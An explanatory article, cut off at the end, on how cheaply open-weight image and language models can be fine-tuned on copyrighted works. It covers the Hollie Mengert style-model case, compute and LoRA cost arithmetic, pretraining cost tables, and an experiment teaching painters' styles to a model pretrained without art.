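# Cheap fine-tuning of open-weight generative models on copyrighted data, and what it means for controlling misuse

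## What are pretraining, fine-tuning and open weights, and why does their cost matter for copyright?

Generative models produce text, images, sound or video after training on large numbers of existing works. Training one from scratch, called pretraining, takes a great deal of computing power. Anyone who has a copy of the finished model can then train it a little further on works of their own choosing, often for a few dollars. This is called fine-tuning. Much of the legal dispute over AI and copyright concerns pretraining, and some developers have responded by training only on works they have permission to use. How far that precaution limits what other people later do with the model depends on fine-tuning.

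An early case shows how cheap fine-tuning can be. Andy Baio's *Invasive Diffusion* (2022), which draws on interviews with both people involved, describes how a Reddit user, the engineering student Ogbogu Kalu, made a model that imitated the style of Hollie Mengert, an illustrator and character designer in Los Angeles. Kalu started from Stable Diffusion, an image model whose developers had released it for free download in August 2022, and trained it further on 32 of Mengert's illustrations. The training took about 2.5 hours on a rented graphics processor (GPU) and cost him less than $2. He put the model online that autumn under an open licence. Anyone who downloaded it could type a description, add the words "holliemengert artstyle", and get a new picture in something like her style.

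Nobody had asked Mengert for permission. She told Baio that she would have refused, and that she could not have given full permission anyway because clients such as Disney and Penguin Random House owned some of the pictures. Kalu had not known her work before, but was helping another Reddit user whose own attempt had gone badly. When he heard that she objected, he removed her name from the model and added a note that she had no connection with it. Two days later he released another model, trained on 40 images by the comic book artist James Daly III.

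### Training a model, and training it again

A generative model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) explains that the weights begin as random values. A training program gives the model an example, measures how far the output is from the expected one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across the whole dataset.

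Pretraining is the first and largest round of training, on a very large general dataset. A language model learns grammar and common facts, and an image model learns what things look like and which words go with them. The result is a base model. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), a legal and technical study of how generative models are made, estimates that the computing and other resources for a base model cost six to eight figures in dollars.

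Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose. The procedure is essentially the same as in pretraining, but it starts from weights that already encode what the model learned there. Stable Diffusion could already draw princesses and forests, so fine-tuning on Kalu's 32 pictures only had to link a new phrase to a certain way of drawing them. A fine-tuner can also leave the base model frozen and train only a small set of added parameters, known as a LoRA adapter, which lowers the cost further.

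Lee and colleagues point out that a model is "base" or "fine-tuned" only in relation to another model, so Kalu's model could have served as somebody else's base. The line between pretraining and fine-tuning can also blur. The developers of SaulLM-7B, a language model for legal work, took an existing model and trained it further on legal text. Practitioners call this continued pretraining, which means fine-tuning on a dataset large enough to add broad knowledge, whereas Kalu's dataset added only a style. The U.S. Copyright Office warns that talking about a model's "training" in general can hide who used which data and for what purpose.

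Kalu could do this because Stable Diffusion has open weights, meaning its developers published the parameters and anyone can run or change the model without the developers' involvement. People often call such models open source, though many developers publish the weights without disclosing anything about the training data. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly keep their weights on their own servers and let customers send in prompts, so they can refuse a prompt or block an output. Some also sell fine-tuning, but the training runs on their machines. A developer who publishes weights gives up these controls. Even if it trained the base model to avoid infringing material, someone else can undo that precaution by fine-tuning, as Lee and colleagues observe. They also think it is impossible to enforce a list of prohibited uses once the parameters are public.

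Holding back the code for a fine-tuning method did not help much either. Kalu used DreamBooth, a technique for teaching an image model a new person, object or style from as few as three to five pictures. Google researchers announced it on August 26, 2022, but released no code because they feared people would use it to mislead. Eleven days later, an engineer at Amazon's cloud division published a working version for Stable Diffusion. By the beginning of November, Baio could follow a YouTube tutorial and fine-tune the model on 30 photographs of himself in about 20 minutes for $0.40.

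The Mengert case is good evidence about the cost of fine-tuning, but it doesn't show whether a base model trained only on images used with permission would have done as well. Stable Diffusion was trained on billions of images from the web, including copyrighted ones, so it had already learned a great deal about illustration before Kalu fine-tuned it on Mengert's work. Some of what it learned came from artists who, like Mengert, had no say in how their work was used.

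People disagree about how well the model imitated Mengert's style. The top comment on Reddit referred to thousands of people copying it "almost exactly". Mengert thought the model had caught brush textures and some colours and shapes, which she regards as the surface of her work, but had missed the characters, which are what clients hire her for.

### What copyright covers

Copyright gives the owner of a work several exclusive rights, and the most important here is reproduction, the right to make copies. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, training involves this right at more than one point. Whoever assembles a dataset has to copy the works into it. The training program makes further, temporary copies as it feeds the works to the model. The finished weights may also contain a copy of a work if the model has memorised it.

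Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce passages or images from its training data nearly word for word or pixel for pixel. Given the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", Stable Diffusion produces a slightly grainy version of a photograph of her from its training data. The Office sees a strong argument that copying a model's weights copies a work if the model has memorised enough of the work's protected expression. Otherwise, passing the weights on does not infringe, even if the training did.

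Whether a model's output infringes copyright depends on whether it is substantially similar to a copyrighted work. Roughly, this means that an ordinary observer would see the same aesthetic appeal in both. Lee and colleagues call the test "qualitative, factual, and frustrating". It has no formula, and a jury decides close cases. The test compares the output with one work at a time, so an output can draw on a million pictures without infringing any of them.

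Copyright doesn't protect a style as such, because it covers the particular expression in a work and leaves its ideas free. Creative Commons' *Copyright & Generative AI Training* (2026) gives the example of Star Wars, whose owners can stop others from selling their own version of it but have no claim on every story about people fighting in space. A general way of drawing faces or laying on colour is closer to the idea of a space battle than to the film. A new picture can look like Mengert's work in general without matching any picture she has made. But Lee and colleagues think only part of a recognisable style is free for everyone, and they call its legal treatment a difficult question.

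Courts have protected characters who appear across several works, and have sometimes relaxed the rule of comparing one work with one work to do so. This matters for image models, which can produce a famous character even when the prompt doesn't name it. When Lee and colleagues asked the image service Midjourney for "an adventurous archaeologist with a whip and a fedora", it returned a man with the features of Indiana Jones. Copyright still doesn't protect the stock elements of a genre. Their request for an "ice princess" returned flowing hair, ice crystals and a lot of blue and white, much as in Disney's *Frozen*, but any illustrator might use those. Word-for-word repetition of a long passage from a novel is easier to judge, because literal copying on that scale is substantial similarity.

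In the United States, the main defence against a copyright claim is fair use, which courts decide case by case by weighing four factors, including the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the original. The European Union has exceptions for text and data mining, which let people copy works they can lawfully access. Owners can opt out in machine-readable form, except when the copying is for scientific research.

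Kalu told Baio that nobody can copyright a style. That is probably a sound defence for most of the pictures his model generates, but it does not cover the copies he needed to make of the 32 training illustrations, some of them Disney's. For those copies, he would have to rely on his other argument, that a court would find the use fair.

### The argument from cheap fine-tuning

A developer can try to avoid these problems by pretraining a model only on permissive data, which means works that are in the public domain, openly licensed, or licensed by their owners for training. The model cannot memorise works that are not in its training data. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes *CommonCanvas*, an image model with the same architecture as Stable Diffusion 2 but trained on Creative Commons images. When its developers prompted both models for "an image of Elsa from Frozen", Stable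 Diffusion 2, which had been trained on copyrighted data, drew her, but *CommonCanvas* did not.

If the developer now publishes the weights, a critic can argue that the precaution will not hold:

1. Fine-tuning costs a tiny share of what pretraining costs.
2. A model trained on permissive data can learn copyrighted works afterwards.
3. The people who do this with open weights are many and hard to see.
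4. So control over pretraining data does not control what people can make with the model.

Evidence on the first premise comes from bills and GPU hours, and it is the easiest to collect. But Kalu spent $2 to imitate just one illustrator's style, and the illustrator herself did not think much of the results. A fair comparison would set the cost of pretraining a model against the cost of fine-tuning that same model to a specified quality on a specified body of work. The fine-tuning will cost more for a library of novels than for 32 drawings.

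Testing the second premise requires a base model whose training data is completely known. Experimenters would fine-tune it on works absent from that data, then compare it with an ordinary base model fine-tuned on the same works. *Opt-In Art* (2024) reports an experiment of this sort, in which a model with no prior exposure to art learned artistic styles from a few examples. Such a test is reliable only if the works were in fact excluded from the training data, and a work can slip in through openly licensed fan art of Elsa or a photograph of a room with a painting on the wall. The result also depends on what "learn" means. Picking up a palette is much easier, and legally much safer, than reproducing a chapter, so success with styles would not establish the premise for characters or text.

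Counts of published models give some evidence for the third premise. Baio found more than 700 models in a single public library on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, about two months after the first public version of DreamBooth for Stable Diffusion. Several of the models popular on Reddit that week were trained on Disney films. This count is a minimum, because it includes only models that people chose to publish. It is also little evidence of how hard the others are to find. Kalu is a poor example of a hidden user, because he rented his GPU from one company, posted the model through another, announced it on a third, and gave an interview. Somebody who trained at home and kept the file would have left none of those traces. The number of such people is unknown, which is the weakest point in the evidence for this premise and may well remain so.

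How well the premises support the conclusion in the fourth line depends on how strongly one reads it. If it means that permissive pretraining cannot by itself prevent people from making infringing things with an open model, the second premise is nearly enough, and the other two show that the problem is a practical one. If it means that the choice of pretraining data makes no difference to what people make, the premises don't establish it even if they are all true, because most people never fine-tune a model. They prompt whatever model or service is available, so what they make depends a good deal on whether the base model can already draw Elsa. Supporting the stronger reading would require knowing how much of the infringing material in circulation comes from fine-tuned models and how much from unmodified base models.

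## Why is fine-tuning so much cheaper than pretraining?

Fine-tuning is cheap mainly because it uses so little data. Pretraining and fine-tuning require roughly the same amount of computation for each piece of data, so fine-tuning a model on a thousandth of the data costs about a thousandth as much. Methods such as LoRA reduce the computation somewhat further, but they reduce memory use more, so fine-tuning can run on computers with less memory.

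### Counting the operations

Engineers estimate the computation needed to train a language model with the rule C = 6ND, which *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) describes as the common approximation. C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes in training.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies a number by the parameter and adds the result to a sum, which is two operations. The training program then works backwards through the model to find out what to adjust. According to *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells fine-tuning, this takes four more operations per parameter, two to carry the error back to the previous layer and two to work out how the parameter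 should change. The count leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, which can add noticeably to the work in very long texts.

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.2 × 10²² operations. Now suppose someone fine-tunes that model with three passes over a million tokens of one author's work, which is seven or eight novels of ordinary length. The model processes 3 million tokens, so the rule gives about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly 1/330,000 of the number used in pretraining.

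The number of parameters is the same in both runs, so it cancels out, and the ratio of computation is 1 trillion tokens divided by 3 million. A larger model increases the computation in both runs by the same factor, but more pretraining data raises the ratio. Inkling, an open-weight model that Thinking Machines released in July 2026, has 975 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion of them for any one token, a design called mixture of experts. Doubleword's *Inkling*, a model description from a company that hosted it, lists the model's training data as over 45 trillion tokens of text, images and audio. The rule gives about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations for that training if we count only the parameters in use. Three passes over the same novels would take 7.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, which is 15 million times fewer.

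The advantage shrinks as the fine-tuning dataset grows. Continued pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens would take a hundredth as many operations as the original run, but over 3,000 times as many as fine-tuning on the novels. It would still cost only about $600 to $1,200 if a GPU rents for $2 to $4 an hour. *Open-Sora 2.0* (2025) describes the last of its video model's three training stages as fine-tuning. It reports that this stage used 5 million high-resolution videos and accounted for $73,700 of the $199,600 total.

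### What LoRA saves

Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter in the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving them all as they are and learning a small correction to add on top. Most of a model's parameters sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. Take one such matrix, W, with d rows and k columns, which the model multiplies by an input x. LoRA changes this step as follows:

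1. The training program freezes W, so its numbers stay fixed.
2. It adds two thin matrices: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. The user chooses r, the rank, and keeps it small. The product BA has the same shape as W.
3. The model now computes Wx + BAx. B starts out full of zeros, so at first the model behaves exactly as before.
4. Training adjusts only the numbers in A and B.
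5. Afterwards the user can keep A and B as a separate file, the adapter, or add BA into W. If they merge the two, the model runs as fast as the original.

W contains d × k numbers, while A and B together contain r × (d + k). If d and k are both 4,096 and the rank r is 16, W has about 16.8 million numbers and the adapter has 131,072, or 0.78% as many. But BA can change W in at most r independent directions. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a task requires only a few. On GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model, they found that a rank of one or two was enough for the tasks they tried, although the matrices were 12,288 numbers wide.

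Although LoRA trains only 0.78% as many numbers, the text still has to pass forward through the whole of W, and the error still has to pass back through it. LoRA removes only the step that works out how W itself should change. Thinking Machines calculates that, for a square matrix with N rows, full fine-tuning takes 3N² multiplications and additions per token, while LoRA takes 2N² + 6Nr. For the matrix above, that is about 67% of the work. Hu and colleagues measured a similar reduction on GPT-3, where LoRA raised training speed from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second on each GPU, cutting training time by about a quarter. In the example with the novels, LoRA would raise the ratio from 330,000 to about half a million.

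LoRA, which trains only a small adapter, mainly saves memory. The usual training method, Adam, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient (the direction and size of the suggested change) and of the gradient's square. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the memory needed to store these averages for every parameter as a main reason for using LoRA, which needs them only for the adapter. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. In full fine-tuning, the gradient and the two averages, at four bytes each, would add another 84 gigabytes. The total of 98 gigabytes is too much for even the 80-gigabyte version of the A100, a common data-centre GPU. An adapter with 0.78% as many parameters as the model adds less than one gigabyte, so training can fit on a 24-gigabyte gaming card if the passages of text are short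 enough.

For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. By adapting only some of the model's matrices, with a rank of 4, they also shrank the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred fully fine-tuned copies would fill 35 terabytes, whereas the original model plus a hundred adapters needs about 354 gigabytes. The adapters' small size is a large part of why people can publish and swap them so easily.

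Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen language models. It found that LoRA, the cheaper method, did as well on small and medium datasets, provided it adapted all the layers. LoRA fell behind when there was more to learn than the adapter could store. The company has a commercial interest in this result, but *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) reports that a team at Hugging Face reproduced it.

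An adapter should have enough capacity to learn one author's collected novels. Thinking Machines cites research in which neural networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, and estimates that ordinary text contains about 1 bit of information per token for a trained model. An adapter 0.78% the size of a 7-billion-parameter model has about 55 million parameters, so it could store about 110 million bits, roughly a hundred times the 1 million bits in a million tokens of fiction. The estimate is rough because the storage figure comes from artificial data and very long training. Capacity would be a limit for a dataset of many billions of tokens. LoRA and full fine-tuning may also learn different things even when their scores agree. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that they change the structure of the weight matrices in very different ways.

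### DreamBooth and textual inversion

LoRA was first developed for language models. In 2022, many people adapted image models with two other methods, which are still used alongside LoRA.

Textual inversion leaves the whole model unchanged and adds only a new word. The model represents each word of a prompt as a list of numbers, a few hundred long in early versions of Stable Diffusion. The training program creates a list for the new word and adjusts it until prompts with that word produce images like the training examples. The resulting file is tiny because it only has to store that list. The method is limited, because the new word can only produce things that the model can already draw.

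DreamBooth, the method behind the Mengert model, changes the model's own weights. It links an unusual word to the example pictures, and usually also trains on pictures of the same general kind of subject, generated by the original model. Without these, a model trained to draw one particular dog may draw every dog that way. The original form of DreamBooth produces a complete new copy of the model, which for Stable Diffusion is several gigabytes.

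People often combine the methods, for example by following DreamBooth's procedure but training a LoRA adapter instead of the full model. *Opt-In Art* trained LoRA adapters on an average of 22 paintings per artist and linked each style to a made-up word in the prompt, as in textual inversion.

### What developers spend on pretraining

The compute needed for pretraining varies widely, even among image models. Developers usually report it in GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one processor working for an hour. *Opt-In Art* gives 150,000 hours on A100s for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 73,800 for *CommonCanvas-SC*. Its own base model, Blank Canvas, took 11,432 hours and was trained only on photographs, using about 9 million images compared with 600 million for Stable Diffusion. Blank Canvas produced somewhat lower-quality images. On a standard set of everyday images, it scored 23.6 on FID, a measure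 of how far generated images are from real ones (lower is better), while Stable Diffusion scored 12.5.

Sehwag, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Stretching Each Dollar*, went much further and pretrained an image model with 1.16 billion parameters for $1,890. They start from a counterpart of the 6ND rule, in which compute is proportional to the number of images processed, times the number of parameters, times the number of patches each image is cut into. They reduced the number of patches by hiding up to 75% of them during most of the training. A small component first mixed information between the patches, so the visible ones still carried some information about the whole image. The run took 2.6 days on eight H100s, the generation of GPU after the A100. Some of the 37 million training images were synthetic, and the $1,890 does not include the cost of training the models that generated them.

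More capable models take more compute to train. *Z-Image* (2025) reports 314,000 GPU hours for an image model with 6 billion parameters, but Microsoft's *Lens* (2026) describes a 3.8-billion-parameter model that matches larger ones on several benchmarks with about 19.3% of Z-Image's training compute. For video, *Seaweed-7B* (2025) reports 665,000 GPU hours, and the survey *Evolution of Video Generative Foundations* (2026) lists about 20 million for NVIDIA's Cosmos. The entry for Inkling is an estimate from the 6ND rule, assuming that an H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, about 40% of its advertised peak.

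| Model | Produces | Training compute | Cost in dollars | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model by Sehwag and colleagues | Images | About 500 H100 hours | $1,890 | Sehwag and colleagues |
| Blank Canvas | Images | 11,432 A100 hours | – | *Opt-In Art* |
| CommonCanvas-SC | Images | 73,800 A100 hours | – | *Opt-In Art* |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Images | 150,000 A100 hours | – | *Opt-In Art* |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Images | 200,000 A100 hours | – | Sehwag and colleagues |
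| Lens | Images | 19.3% of Z-Image's compute | – | *Lens* |
| Z-Image | Images | 314,000 H800 hours | $628,000 | *Z-Image* |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | Video | About 99,800 H200 hours | $199,600 | *Open-Sora 2.0* |
| Seaweed-7B | Video | 665,000 H100 hours | $2–3 million | *Seaweed-7B*; dollars from *Evolution of Video Generative Foundations* |
| Cosmos | Video | About 20 million H100 hours | $60–80 million | *Evolution of Video Generative Foundations* |
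| Inkling | Text | About 7.7 million H100 hours (estimate) | – | Parameters and tokens from Doubleword |

The hours are not directly comparable, because the GPUs differ. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) treats an H100 hour as worth up to three A100 hours. At three to one, Seaweed-7B took about 13 times as much computing as Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with about four times in raw hours. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips, and the H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory.

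The dollar figures also depend on the price of renting GPUs. The costs reported for Z-Image and Open-Sora are both based on an assumed $2 per GPU hour. In late 2026, Together AI's *Pricing* lists H100s at $2.00 per hour for capacity that the company can take back at short notice and $3.99 for ordinary on-demand use. *Measured from the feed* (2026) gives a market range equivalent to about $2 to $8 per hour for similar hardware. At $3.99 an hour, Z-Image would have cost $1.25 million. Lee and colleagues' estimate of six to eight figures for a base model still fits most of the table, but not the two small research models. Someone with $2,000 and considerable skill can now pretrain a modest image model on whatever pictures they like, without anyone else's weights.

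### What fine-tuning costs now

A person can now fine-tune a language model without owning or renting a GPU. Thinking Machines' service Tinker runs the training on its own hardware and charges by the token. By its general release in December 2025, Tinker already supported Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters (SiliconANGLE, 2025). When Thinking Machines published the weights of its model Inkling in July 2026, customers could immediately fine-tune it on Tinker (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026). Tinker trains only LoRA adapters. Huynh explains that this lets many customers share one copy of the base model in memory, which helps make very large models affordable.

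Fine-tuning charges follow the 6ND rule quite closely. Together AI bills for the size of the dataset multiplied by the number of passes, which is D. Tinker's price per token depends on how many parameters the model uses for each token, which is the N that matters for a mixture of experts. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists $4.10 per million tokens for a Qwen model that uses all of its 27 billion parameters, and $1.18 for a larger one that uses 3 billion of its 35 billion. The table shows what three passes over a million tokens would cost at late 2026 prices, with Huynh's July estimate for a rented GPU for comparison.

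| Model | Total parameters | Where | Price per million tokens | Three passes over a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An 8-billion-parameter model | 8 billion | Rented A100 (Huynh) | About $0.09 | About $0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | Tinker (Thinking Machines) | $0.44 | $1.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | Together AI | $0.34 | $4.00 (minimum charge) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | Tinker (Thinking Machines) | $4.84 | $14.52 |
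| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | Together AI | $15.00 | $60.00 (minimum charge) |
| Inkling | 975 billion | Tinker (Thinking Machines) | $5.61 | $16.83 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | Tinker (Thinking Machines) | $32.00 | $96.00 |

Huynh works for Beam, which rents out GPUs, and so has a reason to make renting look cheap. But the estimate is easy to check. An A100 that rents for $1.30 an hour and processes 14 million tokens in that time costs about 9 cents per million tokens, and would process the novels in 13 minutes. The estimate assumes that the user already has working code and keeps the GPU busy.

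At $2 to $4 per GPU hour, Inkling's estimated pretraining would cost $15 million to $31 million, which is one to two million times the $16.83 price of fine-tuning it on the novels. Measured in operations, the ratio was 15 million. The ratio is smaller in money because the retail price of fine-tuning also covers the service's margin and idle hardware. Retail prices are not falling steadily. Tinker raised its training rates by about 10% for most models in July 2026, citing the rising cost of computing.

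A single graphics card can be enough to fine-tune an image model. *The Quadratic Geometry of Flow Matching* (2026) adapted FLUX.1-dev, an open-weight image model, to a new domain in an estimated 14 to 21 hours on one RTX PRO 6000. This workstation card has 96 gigabytes of memory and costs several thousand dollars, so it is more powerful than what most people have at home. The electricity for the run would cost a few dollars.

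A style usually needs less training than that. *Krea 2 Style LoRAs*, a collection from the image-model host fal, contains 1,503 style adapters for one model, most of them trained on about 5 or 10 images each. The person who made them says that results this good were very hard to get from earlier models in so few training steps, though they don't claim that such small datasets give flawless results. This is one person's judgement of their own work, but if it holds more widely, better base models are making fine-tuning cheaper even where the price of a GPU hour stays the same. Kalu's 2.5 hours on the Mengert model were about one sixty-thousandth of the GPU time that went into Stable Diffusion 1.4.

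Some fine-tuning is much more expensive. *Learning Zero-Shot Subject-Driven Video Generation Using 1% Compute* (2025) estimates that CustomCrafter, a method for teaching a video model one particular subject, needs 100 to 300 A100 hours, or $130 to $390 at Huynh's rate. The developers of a rival method made this estimate, and they had to guess how long each training step takes. Reinforcement learning, in which the model generates images and a program scores them, can also be costly. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* cites about 2,000 GPU hours for one such run on an image model, and about 90 for a newer method that reached a high score on the same benchmark. These runs teach a model to follow prompts more accurately, not to imitate an artist.

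### What the headline figures leave out

Almost all of these figures cover only computing. Before the experimenters in *Opt-In Art* could train Blank Canvas, they had to remove artworks from a large set of photographs. They filtered first by caption, which removed 4.7% of the pictures, and then by image content, which removed 16.7%. They also inspected thousands of images by hand to set the thresholds and check the result. A language model that can read images had already written the captions. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* describes how the developers of *CommonCanvas* had to generate captions themselves, because openly licensed photographs mostly come without usable ones. This work is especially heavy for developers who use only permissively licensed data. A fine-tuner may need to find and caption only twenty pictures, but even an afternoon of that labor probably costs more than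 the computing.

The cost figures also leave out failed and preliminary runs. The $199,600 for Open-Sora 2.0 covers a single full training run, not what its developers spent finding settings that worked. Fine-tuning also involves failed runs, on a smaller scale. Huynh cites a tutorial in which someone trained Qwen3-8B for four passes over 7,244 examples and used about $25 of credit, including the failed attempts. In an experiment on imitating novelists, the median cost was $81 per author. Both sums are well above the $1.32 in the table, but still small.

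Running the finished model adds a further cost, which is very small for images. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* measured 1.75 seconds per image on an A100, so $2 of GPU time at Huynh's rate pays for about 3,000 images. Video takes far longer. In *WorldReasonBench* (2026), a test of video models, the open-weight models took 30 seconds to 5 minutes per video on an H100. *Measured from the feed* puts the computing cost of an eight-second clip from a mid-range commercial model at $0.30 to $1.20. At those rates, a thousand clips would cost $300 to $1,200, which is probably more than the fine-tuning cost.

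## Can an image model learn an artist's style it has never seen?

An image model can learn to imitate a painter from about twenty pictures, even if its pretraining data contained no paintings. The main evidence is the experiment in *Opt-In Art*, whose base model, Blank Canvas, learned only from photographs. Fine-tuning can therefore add a style that the developer left out of the pretraining data. With fictional characters, a model trained on openly licensed photographs can sometimes draw them without any fine-tuning.

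### A base model without paintings

After the experimenters filtered out art, 9.11 million photographs remained. One experimenter checked 10,000 of them by hand and found some art in 71, or about 0.7%, compared with 315 in a sample of the same size before filtering. More than half of the 71 showed sculptures, most of the others showed logos or art installations, and none showed a painting. The experimenters estimate that about a third of the images used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4, or more than 191 million, contain art.

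If the sample is representative, about 65,000 pictures containing some art stayed in the dataset, but they probably don't explain the results. Finding no paintings among 10,000 pictures makes it unlikely that the whole dataset holds more than about 2,700, and those would be by many different painters. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many pictures of a style or a face a model must see in pretraining to imitate that style or face. They ranked hundreds of artists and public figures by how often each appeared in Stable Diffusion's training data, and found that imitations improved sharply at roughly 200 to 600 pictures. The figure is approximate because they inferred it from finished models, without training new ones on more or fewer pictures. Still, it would be surprising if that many pictures by any one painter had slipped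 past the filter.

Knowledge of art could also have entered the model through its text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers that guide the drawing. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions, so CLIP already connects the words "Van Gogh" with a certain look. Blank Canvas uses BERT, a language model trained only on text. BERT may have learned that Van Gogh was a painter, but it has no information about what his paintings look like. The rest of Blank Canvas was trained from scratch.

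A further check used textual inversion, which tests prior knowledge because the new word it learns can only make a model produce what it can already draw. Given Van Gogh's paintings as examples, the method produced his style in Stable Diffusion 1.4 but not in Blank Canvas.

### Teaching it one painter at a time

The experimenters chose 17 artists with distinctive styles from WikiArt, an online collection of paintings. For each artist, they picked 9 to 50 works that were consistent in colour, brushwork and content, and trained a LoRA adapter on them for 1,000 steps. This selection made the task easier than learning the full range of an artist's work.

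Image models of this kind learn by removing noise. The training program adds random noise to a picture, the model predicts what the noise was, and the program adjusts the weights to make the prediction more accurate. The adapter's training combined two measures of error:

- **Style loss.** The program adds noise to a painting and gives the model a caption of the scene followed by "in the style of sks art", where "sks" is a meaningless word reserved for the new style. The loss is ‖predicted noise − actual noise‖², the squared difference between the two.
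- **Content loss.** The program uses the same noisy painting but leaves the style phrase out of the caption. The loss is ‖adapted model's prediction − original model's prediction‖². It is zero if the adapter changes nothing when the phrase is absent.

The total loss is the style loss plus 50 times the content loss. With the style loss alone, training can succeed by making every picture look painted, whatever the prompt. The content loss penalises that, so the adapter has to link the painted look to the phrase. In a test where the model restyled existing pictures, adding the content loss raised the style score from 0.14 to 0.29.

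An adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, did at least as well as one of rank 64. It scored 0.29 for style against 0.21, though it kept somewhat less of the original picture's content. So by this measure, learning a painter's style needs very little of an adapter's capacity.

### How good the imitations were

The style score comes from a separate model, which Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues trained on about 512,000 images with style labels (*Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, 2024). The model turns each picture into a list of numbers, and pictures in the same style get similar lists, largely regardless of what they depict. The score is the similarity between two pictures' lists.

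The table shows the results for generating new pictures from a prompt. StyleAligned carries a style over to new images without training. For the last column, people saw three real works by an artist and two generated pictures, and chose the generated picture closer to the artist's style.

| Method | Base model | Style score | How often people preferred the Blank Canvas adapter to it |
|---|---|---|---|
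| Adapter | Blank Canvas | 0.34 | – |
| Artist's name in the prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.22 | 76.2% |
| StyleAligned | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.47 | 31.5% |
| StyleAligned | Blank Canvas | 0.22 | – |

The 76.2% is less impressive than it looks because the adapter had learned from a hand-picked set of the artist's paintings, whereas Stable Diffusion got only a name. The comparison mostly shows that examples help. StyleAligned is a better test of how much art in pretraining helps, because it involves no training and has to rely on what the base model can already draw. Its score fell from 0.47 to 0.22 when the experimenters moved it from Stable Diffusion to Blank Canvas, which had little it could use.

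The fairest comparison uses the same kind of adapter on both base models. When the experimenters compared them this way at restyling existing pictures, people rated the two about equally. That is good evidence that an adapter can make up for art missing from the training data, but restyling is the easier task because the original picture supplies the composition.

None of the scores in the table is high. Somepalli and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a score below 0.5 for a single image means the artist's style is absent and one above 0.8 strongly indicates its presence. The scores in *Opt-In Art* are averages over many images and artists, so the rule may not carry over exactly. The scores are better for ranking methods than for showing that any method came close to the original. In comparisons that included real paintings, people picked the Blank Canvas image 17.5% of the time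 and the Stable Diffusion image 11.1%. The study uses 2,242 answers from 42 people recruited online, after the experimenters excluded those who answered too fast or failed a check question.

They also trained an adapter on 11 works by a living painter, Alan Kenny, with his permission, and showed him the results. He thought people who knew his work would recognise his style: "They would spot it, and I spot it." He singled out the way the model graded colour across landscapes and shapes. But he thought the pictures were weak in composition, which he plans meticulously in his own work. Hollie Mengert had a similar complaint about the model trained on her illustrations. These are only two artists, but both thought fine-tuning had captured the surface of their work better than the decisions behind it.

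The experimenters then used a data attribution method to estimate which training pictures most influenced the imitations. For an image in the style of Picasso, the top five were all paintings from the small fine-tuning set, but for images in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein, the top matches were photographs of real scenes. They conclude that photographs may already contain much of what a model needs for artistic style, which is plausible because photographs also have colour, edges and texture. But this kind of attribution relies on similarity between pictures, so it may pick a photograph because it shows the same subject, even if the photograph contributed nothing to the style.

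### What the experiment leaves open

The experimenters chose their photographs because they contained no art, not because of their licences, so Blank Canvas is not an example of a model trained on permissive data. In one respect it is a harder test, because openly licensed collections usually include some paintings and drawings. If an adapter can teach a painter's style to a model trained on no paintings or drawings, it should work at least as well on a model trained on some.

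The larger gap is that the experiment tested style, which copyright doesn't protect as such. *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023) suggests that generating generic images in an art style may be less risky than generating specific copyrighted works. Most of the artists *Opt-In Art* names are also long dead, and work as old as Van Gogh's can be copied without permission.

In one small demonstration, the experimenters used DreamBooth to teach Blank Canvas a particular barn from seven photographs, and the model could then place that barn in new scenes. This comes closer to the problem of characters, which also have to stay recognisable from one picture to the next. But barns, unlike cartoon characters, are common in photographs. The training also included 200 pictures generated by Stable Diffusion, so some of what the model learned came indirectly from a model trained on art.

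### Elsa, SpongeBob and open licences

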